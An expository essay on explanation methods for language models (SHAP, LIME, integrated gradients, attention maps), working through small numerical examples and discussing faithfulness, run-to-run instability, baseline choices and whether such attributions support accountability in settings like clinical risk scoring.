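# Explaining language model outputs with SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and attention maps, and how far this improves accountability

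## What these explanations are, and what accountability requires of them

SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and attention maps are methods for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. Each gives every word of the input a number meant to show how much that word contributed, and software usually displays the numbers as highlighted text. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations and SHAP for SHapley Additive exPlanations, while integrated gradients and attention maps are named after the quantities they use from inside the model. The methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field whose supporters hope to promote trust in automated decisions, satisfy legal requirements and keep someone accountable for the results. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) list these hopes in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making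 Algorithms* and dispute the one about accountability.

### From a text to a list of scores

A language model is a function that turns a sequence of tokens into numbers. Software first splits the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a classifier, the number that matters is a score for the whole text. A hospital might use one to estimate, from a discharge note, the probability that the patient will return within thirty days. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that adapted BERT, a much-studied model suited to comprehension tasks, to recognise fake news, and then used LIME to list the words that raised or lowered the probability of "fake".

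Chatbots rest on models that generate text. Here the output is a probability for each token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule, which Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply to a prompt and its response:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

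The probability of an answer is the product of one factor per token, so a two-token answer with factors of 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.4. Anyone explaining a 200-token answer must therefore first decide whether to explain one token, one claim or the whole product, whereas an explanation of a classifier has an obvious target. Shilpika and colleagues point out that the probabilities are easy to obtain when a person runs the model locally. A patient or customer who reaches the model through a chatbot or a vendor's interface may lack these numbers, which many of the methods start from.

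An attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of the input, for a single output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates the importance of token i to the prediction. Suppose a classifier puts a patient's risk at 0.72, and the attribution gives +0.20 to "oxygen", +0.11 to "alone" and −0.04 to "daughter". A reader would take this to mean that "oxygen" raised the risk most and "daughter" lowered it slightly. The meaning of a score of 0.20 depends on the method. Some methods delete words and measure the change in the output, while others use quantities from inside the model.

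These attributions are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training and without altering the model. Lima and colleagues contrast post-hoc explanation with transparent models such as a simple linear regression, whose arithmetic a person can follow and repeat. The attributions are also local, meaning each one explains a single output for a single input. An explanation of one patient's risk score doesn't describe how the model treats elderly patients in general. An attribution displayed as highlighted text, darker where the score is higher, is called a saliency map. The technique came from image recognition, where researchers scored each pixel of a picture (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*).

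Even a perfect list of scores for individual words leaves out how the words relate to each other. Sun describes a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The highlights might fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but single scores cannot show that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence, which is what supports the verdict. Similarly, a dark highlight on "chest pain" doesn't show whether the word "denies" before it affected the output.

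Language models can also write explanations or set out reasoning steps before answering. Sun treats these as separate kinds of explanation with their own limitations. An attribution is calculated, so the model's fluency doesn't affect how convincing it looks.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for confusing two qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

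Chaszczewicz borrows a small example from a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace. A question-answering model receives two sentences, "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question where Sandra is. The model's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much each token feeds into the next stage of the computation, are highest on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. A person would look there too, so the highlight is plausible. But when the researchers shifted the weight to "garden" in John's sentence, the output stayed almost the same. The highlight therefore fails to establish that the answer depended on Sandra's sentence at all. Here that does no harm, because both people are in the garden. Had John gone to the kitchen, it would matter a good deal whether the model had tracked the right person, and a user who trusted the highlight would believe that the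 question was settled. (Other researchers soon disputed how much such swaps prove about attention in general.)

Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because it gives the judge a false reason for confidence.

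Users cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation, and when they approve of a highlight they are reporting only that it seems plausible. Evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come from experiments on the model, not from user opinions. A common experiment is to erase the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes. This test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. The example of the two Rodneys shows how that assumption can fail.

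They also expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will not match the model's behaviour for some inputs. It makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task and particular inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for this that a researcher can check. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input in a stated way. The alteration must also be of a kind the model met in training. If the test masks words, for example, the model must have been trained on masked text. Otherwise the output may change more because the altered text is unfamiliar than because the missing words were important.

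### Someone who answers, and someone to answer to

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions, whereas faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. The dominant definition of accountability in writing on AI comes from public administration. Bovens set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), while trying to establish whether European officials answered to anyone. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a body of professional peers. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He also held that transparency is not enough, because publishing a document does not oblige any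 particular forum to scrutinise it.

An attribution can enter this relation only as part of what the actor tells the forum, and even there it fits imperfectly. The forum examines conduct, such as a hospital's decision to buy a system, a developer's choice of training data, or a doctor's decision to follow a score. The attribution concerns the output of a program, and no forum can discipline a program as it could a doctor. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, though their increasingly human manner encourages users to treat them as if they were.

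*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes an official who has to rank candidates and uses a software rating to do it. She truthfully explains that, given her time and education, relying on the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate way to do the job. The paper concludes that accountability has still not been achieved. A saliency map would let her add that certain words in the file had raised the rating, but it would not help her argue that those words ought to count, or name the person who decided that they should.

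Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides accountability into a request for information, a discussion and a sanction, and observes that work on AI tends to focus on the request and the response. He writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He treats explainability as one of several things that can support accountability.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that followers of Bovens regard transparency and explainability as necessary but insufficient for accountability. That seems right if "explanation" means a responsible person's account of a decision, but it is doubtful for attributions. Kun describes audit studies in which two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers have proposed similar designs for algorithms. An auditor could expose discrimination by comparing outputs for matched inputs,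 without looking at any saliency maps.

Finding the actor is also difficult because so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes these contributors by the records each can produce. The company that trains the model has its evaluation reports and its model card, a document describing the model. The application developer has logs and a rationale for the design, the deploying organisation has policies and audit trails, and the professional who uses the output has review records and a signature. None of these records is an attribution. The review also finds that researchers cover oversight and disclosure most often and enforcement and redress least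 often, although enforcement and redress give accountability its force.

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can do harm. A system that appears to give reasons looks like an agent that people can blame, which draws attention away from its developers. People who learn which factors counted in a decision about them may also seem to have had control over it, and so to share responsibility, although in practice they could change nothing. The argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how large the risk is, but it has some support from earlier studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms were explainable.

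### Four tests

If accountability depends on what people can do with an explanation, the value of an attribution comes down to four questions:

1. Is the explanation true of the model?
2. Does it help a user catch a wrong output?
3. Does it help a developer or an auditor find a fault in the system?
4. Does it give an affected person grounds for challenging a decision?

An explanation that meets one standard may fail another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false as a description of the model. An experiment that measured only the users' accuracy would count this as a success. Conversely, a faithful attribution may spread its scores over so many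 small words that a busy reader learns nothing from it.

Finding a fault usually takes more than one explanation. If the name of a hospital ward gets a high score in one patient's note, an engineer has reason to be suspicious, but showing that the model relies on ward names takes many notes and a check of what happens when the names change. A person affected by a decision has only that decision to examine. To contest it, they need to know of something disputable, such as an error in the record or a factor that should not have counted, and they need some assurance that it affected the result. A forum must then be willing to hear the complaint.

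Medicine and question answering are good settings for these questions, for different reasons. In a clinic the stakes are high, and the users are experts who could, in principle, notice when a highlight makes no medical sense. Medicine also already has forums for accountability, such as the disciplinary tribunals Bovens mentions, which examine how far an individual physician's performance met professional standards. Chaturvedi and colleagues hold that a clinician who reads a generated summary keeps the duty of care. Clinicians in a 2019 survey that Chaszczewicz cites saw explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". A doctor who defends a decision with an unfaithful highlight is in much the same position as the judge with the reoffending score.

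Clinical outputs are hard to check, however. It may take weeks to learn whether a risk estimate was sound, and one patient's outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was right. Experimenters can immediately check the answers to many factual questions, so they can count how often people accept a wrong answer, an error known as overreliance, and compare people who saw highlights with people who saw only the answer. But the participants are often not experts, and their mistakes have little consequence for them or anyone else.

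## How LIME and SHAP score words by removing them

LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of a model. They run it on many copies of a text, each with some words missing, and estimate each word's contribution from the changes in the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove those parts, which output they examine, and how they turn the results into scores.

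The simplest way to score words is to leave out one at a time and record how the model's output changes. This fails when the remaining words are enough to support the same prediction. In an example from *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier rates the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive, and its confidence stays at 1.0 whichever word is removed. Every word would score zero, although something in the sentence made the classifier confident. LIME and SHAP therefore remove several words at once, in many combinations.

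### A note with two words

A hypothetical model reads a patient's note and produces a risk score. The note says only "no pain", so keeping or removing each word gives four possible versions.

| Words kept | Risk score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.10 |
| "pain" | 0.70 |
| "no" and "pain" | 0.20 |

Researchers call the rule behind such a table a value function. It gives the model's score for any subset of the words, with the rest removed. The empty text in the top row is the baseline. By itself, "no" leaves the risk score unchanged, while "pain" raises it by 0.60. Putting "no" in front of "pain" cancels most of that rise.

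Leaving out one word at a time uses only three of the four rows. Removing "no" raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.70, so "no" scores −0.50. Removing "pain" lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.10, so "pain" scores +0.10.

### LIME fits a simple model around one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the premise that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. LIME imitates it there with a linear model, which gives each word a fixed number of points and adds up the points for the words present. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software does this:

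1. Choose at random how many different words to delete, from one to all of them, and then choose at random which ones. Repeat this 5,000 times.
2. Run the original model on each shortened text and record its score.
3. Give each shortened text a weight, which is larger the more of the original it keeps.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the presence or absence of each word, with errors on heavily weighted texts counting for more.
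5. Show the user the largest coefficients of the linear model. These are the attribution.

The weight comes from a formula with one adjustable number, the kernel width ν:

weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of words kept)

At the default width of 0.25, a twenty-word sentence with one word missing gets a weight of 0.99. With half its words missing it gets 0.50, and with a single word left, less than 0.01. The fitting step then looks for the coefficients that make this sum as small as possible:

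Σ weight × (model's score − linear model's score)²

Ribeiro and colleagues also limited how many words an explanation could contain, because readers can't take in hundreds of coefficients. They used Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak inputs, to choose the words, and then fitted the coefficients.

To apply LIME to the invented note, suppose that each of its four versions appears once in the sample. Give the full note a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The best-fitting linear model is

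risk = 0.43 − 0.40 × ("no" present) + 0.20 × ("pain" present)

LIME therefore gives "no" a score of −0.40 and "pain" a score of +0.20. The linear model predicts 0.23 for the full note, close to the true 0.20, but it predicts 0.43 for the empty text, where the true score is 0.10, because the empty text has so little weight. The two word scores add up to −0.20, although the real model's output rises by 0.10 between the empty text and the full note. Palikhe and colleagues count this among LIME's shortcomings, since a reader may mistake the scores for a breakdown of the output.

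LIME can still expose a badly trained model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, which an outsider could not have checked without the training data.

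### SHAP averages over every order

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. When SHAP is applied to text, the players are words. The calculation starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in output. Because the credit depends on the order in which the words are added, a word's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

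The words in the invented note can be added in two orders. If "no" comes first, it adds nothing, and "pain" then adds 0.10. If "pain" comes first, it adds 0.60, and "no" then takes away 0.50. The Shapley value of "no" is the average of 0 and −0.50, which is −0.25. For "pain", it is the average of 0.10 and 0.60, which is +0.35.

For a text of M words, the general formula for word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

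The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, s is the number of words in S, and v is the value function. The bracket on the right is the change in v when word i joins S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With two words, the fraction is one half for both subsets.

Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three axioms. The first, local accuracy, which many papers call completeness, requires the scores to add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the baseline. In the example, −0.25 + 0.35 = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The second, missingness, requires a score of zero for anything absent from the original text. The third, consistency, requires that if the model changes and a word's effect is at least as large as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score must not fall.

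For a given value function, Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. Different rules for "removing" a word produce different value functions and therefore different Shapley values, and each set of values has those properties.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if the weights are right. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a text that keeps s of its M words the weight

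(M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of M. For the empty text and the full text the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite, which means that the linear model must match the real one exactly at both ends. In the example it must give 0.10 for the empty text and 0.20 for the full note, so the scores have to add up to 0.10. The version with "no" alone would fit best with a score of 0, and the version with "pain" alone with a score of 0.60. Together these exceed the permitted total by 0.50. Since the two versions have equal weight, the regression takes 0.25 off each and arrives at −0.25 and +0.35.

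KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical, so for a twenty-word sentence, a version with one word left gets the same weight as a version with one word missing. Each gets about 50,000 times the weight of any particular version with ten words. LIME gives the nearly empty version almost no weight, so its scores describe the model's behaviour close to the full text, whereas Shapley values describe its behaviour across the whole range from empty text to full text.

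### Different rankings from the same four numbers

| Method | "no" | "pain" | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one word | −0.50 | +0.10 | "no" |
| LIME, with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | −0.40 | +0.20 | "no" |
| SHAP | −0.25 | +0.35 | "pain" |

All three rows are calculated correctly from the same model and note. A doctor looking at the SHAP scores would see "pain" highlighted most strongly in a note that denies pain. With LIME, the denial would stand out. SHAP's −0.25 for "no" is an average of two effects, 0 and −0.50, and adding "no" doesn't lower the risk by 0.25 in any version of the note.

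The kernel width alone can reverse LIME's ranking. At the default width, the empty text would get a weight of about 0.0003, and LIME's scores would be −0.50 and +0.10, the same as for leaving out one word. With a very large width, all four versions would count equally, and the scores would be −0.25 and +0.35, the same as SHAP's. This exact match with SHAP is specific to two-word texts. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar effect in a real restaurant review, where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width and thought the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

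### Settings behind a highlighted text

Someone also has to decide what counts as a unit of text. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a model that diagnoses flu, and their figure treats "no fatigue" as a single piece of evidence against the diagnosis. Software that splits text at spaces would score "no" and "fatigue" separately. Ferret, a library of explanation methods, runs LIME on the model's tokens, so a long medical term may get several scores, one for each fragment.

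Repeated words raise a related problem because LIME's standard procedure, as Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, deletes every occurrence of a chosen word together. In the note "no fever, no cough, no pain", "no" would get one score for all three denials, and the doctor could not tell which of them had lowered the risk.

Libraries that offer LIME also sample differently. DIANNA's *lime_text* generates 5,000 altered texts by default and reports ten words or other units. Interpreto generates 100, with a removal probability of 0.5. If each word in a twenty-word sentence is removed with that probability, only about one sample in 5,000 will be missing just one or two words, compared with one in ten under the procedure that Mardaoui and Garreau describe. This large difference matters because LIME is supposed to describe the model's behaviour close to the original text, and a user who sees only the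 highlights cannot detect the difference.

### Texts unlike anything the model has read

A language model has no natural way to represent a missing word. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) lists the main options: delete the word, replace it with a neutral placeholder, or draw substitutes from a set of possible words and average the results. Even descriptions of LIME differ. Mardaoui and Garreau describe it as deleting words, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces them with a token for unknown words. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) follows a common practice for Shapley values and uses a padding token, which normally only fills out short texts.

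Lundberg and Lee's own, more demanding definition sets the value of keeping only "pain" as the model's average output over all the notes that contain "pain", weighted by how often each note occurs. Nobody can collect all those notes, so every practical version of SHAP approximates the average. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and ask researchers to report it along with the scores.

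Most of these procedures produce texts that no one would write. LIME's sampling deletes slightly more than half of the distinct words on average. ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a documentation page for a library that follows LIME, shows a typical result that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The explanation depends on a classifier's scores for thousands of such fragments, even though the classifier was trained on complete messages.

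*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can distort an attribution. A sentiment classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. When a padding token replaces the second comma, the probability drops to 0.890. Simple subtraction would credit the comma with 0.089, but Kim and colleagues think it more likely that the probability dropped because the padding token made the sentence unfamiliar to the classifier.

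Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, accept that an attribution is true of a particular model if replacing a token lowered its output, but argue that this isn't the information people expect. In their example, a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token. The model was given no mask tokens while it was being trained on the task, so its score for one depends largely on design choices and on the random numbers that training started from. The explanation subtracts that score from the score for the real word, so a user who wants to know what the model learned from its data gets an answer that depends partly on those random numbers.

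Kim and colleagues proposed replacing each word with others that would plausibly fit, and averaging the outputs, weighted by how likely each replacement is. The average score of words that human annotators had marked as neutral fell, as hoped, from 0.175 to 0.053. But a likely replacement often means much the same as the original word, so an important word can also get a low score. *Double Trouble* argues against explaining classifiers with substitutes of this kind.

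Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing tokens by applying each to the same random tokens in test sentences and measuring how much accuracy fell. They treated a larger drop as a sign that the altered sentences were more unusual for the model. Using mask tokens lowered accuracy comparatively little, as did telling the model to ignore the removed positions. Deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best option, and averaging over likely replacements regularly lowered it by more than ten. The last figure is hard to interpret because a fluent replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In Kim and colleagues' example, one candidate to replace the comma is "not", which lowers the probability to 0.457.

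The remedy that worked best for Hase and colleagues was to add copies of the training texts with most of their tokens removed, so that the model learned to handle incomplete texts. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it made the models more robust to missing tokens, by up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between the kinds of removal. Only someone who can retrain the model can do this. A hospital that buys a finished system, or a patient who wants to question its output, has to accept whatever the model does with incomplete texts.

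### Why the scores change from run to run

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the words. A twenty-word sentence has 2^20, or 1,048,576, subsets, and each additional word doubles the number. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for BERT on a data-centre graphics processor, evaluating them all would take about five hours. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates a random sample of the subsets, and a different sample gives different scores.

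Yang and colleagues measured how much KernelSHAP's token rankings vary between runs. They ran it five times on each of 500 restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which subsets the software draws. They then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Samples per review | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
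|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

At 200 samples, a common setting in the literature, two runs share on average about one of their five most important tokens. A hospital that explains a risk score when it makes a decision, and again when the patient complains, could give different reasons for the same score. Results were somewhat better on a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, with correlations of 0.24, 0.52 and 0.76. On both tasks, stability had already fallen noticeably at twenty tokens and generally got worse as texts grew longer. Patient notes are usually far longer than that. Yang and colleagues suggest that text is especially difficult because a single word or phrase can change the output greatly, and a small sample may miss the combinations that matter.

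LIME has the same weakness in principle. Ribeiro and colleagues called it "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant texts get little weight. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that its coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. However, the number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and it becomes unreasonably large for long texts or small widths. LIME did much better than this worst case in their experiments. They built a model that looks for "food", or for "about" and "everything" together, and explained its output for a review of 35 distinct words a hundred times. With 5,000 samples, the coefficients stayed close to the predicted values, and the three relevant words stood out. That is good evidence for short texts and very simple models. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to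 overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Users have more reason for caution when the model is a language model reading a long note than when it is a three-word rule.

Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same highlights every time, but that explanation is still only one of many the method could have produced. Running the method with several different seeds and reporting how much the scores vary would be more informative, though it would take more computation.

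Yang and colleagues tried to get stable scores with less computation by training a second model to predict them. They trained it on careful estimates for a set of texts, which took roughly three minutes per review to compute. The second model explains a new text in under 50 milliseconds and always gives the same scores for the same text. However, it also repeats its errors every time, and an auditor would have two models to check. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) presents the same approach and still describes the computation needed for Shapley values in large pretrained models as prohibitive.

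### PartitionSHAP scores groups of words

PartitionSHAP needs fewer evaluations because it considers fewer combinations. It arranges the words in a tree of nested groups, where neighbouring words might form phrases and phrases might form clauses. It first divides the credit between the two largest groups, then divides each group's share between its two parts, and continues down to single words. While dividing the credit within one group, it keeps or removes each outside group as a block, so it never tests most of the possible subsets. The *Exact explainer* page of SHAP's documentation identifies the results as Owen values, which come from applying Shapley's rule repeatedly to nested groups.

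According to SHAP's documentation, the number of model evaluations grows quadratically with the length of the text if the tree is balanced. Doubling the length then requires about four times as many evaluations, whereas with exact Shapley values it squares the number. But the scores now depend on the tree as well as on the value function.

If the software reaches its limit on evaluations early, it may give a group of words one score instead of scoring each word. According to SHAP's guide *Partition explainer*, this works well for text because it makes sense to credit adjacent words together. In the invented note, "no pain" would get a single score of +0.10, the difference between the model's outputs for the full note and the empty text. The reader would no longer have to choose between two rankings, but would not learn that the two words have opposite effects. In a longer note, the result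 would depend on where the tree divides the sentence. If "patient reports no" falls into one group and "chest pain" into another, the denial and the symptom get separate scores again.

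## How integrated gradients and attention maps score words from inside the model

Someone who has access to the model itself, not just its outputs, can explain it without deleting any words from the input. Integrated gradients measures how the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Attention maps show weights that the model computes while producing its output.

### What a gradient measures

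A language model begins by replacing every token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned in training. A word is either in a text or not, but an embedding can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes in response. Software computes the gradient for all the tokens together in a backward pass, which works from the model's output back to its input. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) timed one such pass at 0.027 seconds, against 0.069 seconds for running the model forwards.

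To take gradients of the invented note "no pain", we need a risk score for words that are only partly present. Let n and p stand for "no" and "pain", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). One smooth function that agrees with the note's four known scores is

F(n, p) = 0.10 + 0.60p − 0.50np

The gradient of F is −0.50p for "no" and 0.60 − 0.50n for "pain". Both words are present in the full note, so the gradients are −0.50 and +0.10. These equal the scores from leaving out one word at a time, because F changes at a constant rate when only one word varies. In a real model that rate is not constant, so the two calculations usually differ.

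A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Researchers call this saturation. A note that mentions chest pain five times could also cause it. If the predicted risk is already 0.99, slightly weakening any one mention would barely change it, so all five would score close to zero.

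### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The bracket in front is the distance from the baseline to the input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

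For "no pain", with both words absent at the baseline, n and p rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient averages −0.25 for "no" and +0.35 for "pain". These averages are the words' scores, and they add up to 0.10, as completeness requires. They also equal the note's Shapley values, though this isn't true for every function.

For a real text, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a baseline embedding for every token.
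2. Make a series of blends between the baseline and the text, each a little closer to the text.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient for every number in every embedding.
4. Average the gradients over the blends, and multiply each average by the difference between the text's number and the baseline's.
5. Add up the results within each token's embedding to get one score per token.
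6. Check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and use more blends if they don't.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. With 20 blends, their summation formula scores "no" at −0.2625 and "pain" at +0.3375, for a total of 0.075 instead of the correct 0.10. With 100 blends, the total is 0.095.

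The check in step 6 tests only the arithmetic. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) raised the number of blends from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier, and the discrepancy fell from 0.304 to 0.055. Yet the scores were hardly any better at identifying words whose removal changed the prediction. More blends make the calculation more accurate for a given baseline, but the scores still depend on which baseline is used.

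Integrated gradients involves no random sampling, so repeated runs with the same settings give the same scores. It has also helped developers find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds. In both cases, someone who knew what to expect noticed an odd score and investigated.

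### Choosing a baseline for text

Black pixels are a reasonable way to represent the absence of input in an image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, though they acknowledged that it doesn't correspond to any valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an all-zero embedding can stand for a word with no importance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, a 2020 paper, reports that its integrated gradients scores showed no discernible pattern, and speculates that this is because zero doesn't suit word embeddings.

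Padding tokens are a common alternative. Enguehard's objection is that nothing prevents the padding embedding from lying close to a real word. Suppose that in the invented model it lies halfway to "pain", so that the path starts at n = 0 and p = 0.5:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | "no" | "pain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0, p = 0 | 0.10 | −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| n = 0, p = 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.375 | +0.175 | −0.20 |
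| n = 0, p = 1 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The word with the larger score changes from "pain" to "no", and every row passes the completeness check. The last row uses "pain" alone as the baseline. This makes sense for a doctor who wants to know how the denial changed the risk, but it is misleading if the highlighted text doesn't mention the baseline.

Developers can test whether a baseline is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's output is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares texts made entirely of mask tokens, which some models learn to fill in during training, with texts made entirely of padding. At lengths of 25 tokens or more, the output was 0.05 to 0.08 for masks and 0.69 to 1.12 for padding. With a single token, it was about 1.4 for both. Masks therefore looked neutral only in longer texts, and a two-word note might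 have no neutral baseline of either kind.

Enguehard also preferred a mask baseline to padding. He tested both by hiding the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and recording how far the prediction fell. On short movie reviews, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the fall was 0.445 with the mask baseline and 0.251 with padding. A larger fall suggests that the model relied on the high-scoring words, though a test that hides words may favour a mask baseline, which also hides them.

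GPT-2, an early text-generating model, has no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding instead for such models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a text generator, Steerling-8B, that was trained to reconstruct masked passages, so that a mask came to represent "no information at this position". Some systems place fixed instructions around the user's text. For these, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) describes a baseline that keeps the instructions and replaces only the user's words with padding.

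The straight line from the baseline to the text also causes problems, because a point halfway between a mask and "pain" is not the embedding of any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) replaced the line with steps through real words. Enguehard was more concerned that all the words change at once, which can blend them into something with a different meaning from the original sentence. His version moves one word at a time from a mask to its real value and holds the others fixed.

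Enguehard states that, in his method, the integral for each word equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Apart from rescaling, his word scores are therefore the same as those from masking one word at a time, which takes only one extra run of the model per word. His method did better than ordinary integrated gradients in most of his tests, but it loses the original's averaging over different contexts, and it would fail on a sentence where, whichever word is masked, the remaining words are enough to produce the same output.

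Ordinary integrated gradients can fail too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) constructs a case where the output stays constant along the whole line, so every score is zero. Those zeros are correct for that baseline, because the output is the same at both ends, but they would not help a doctor who wants to know why the risk was low.

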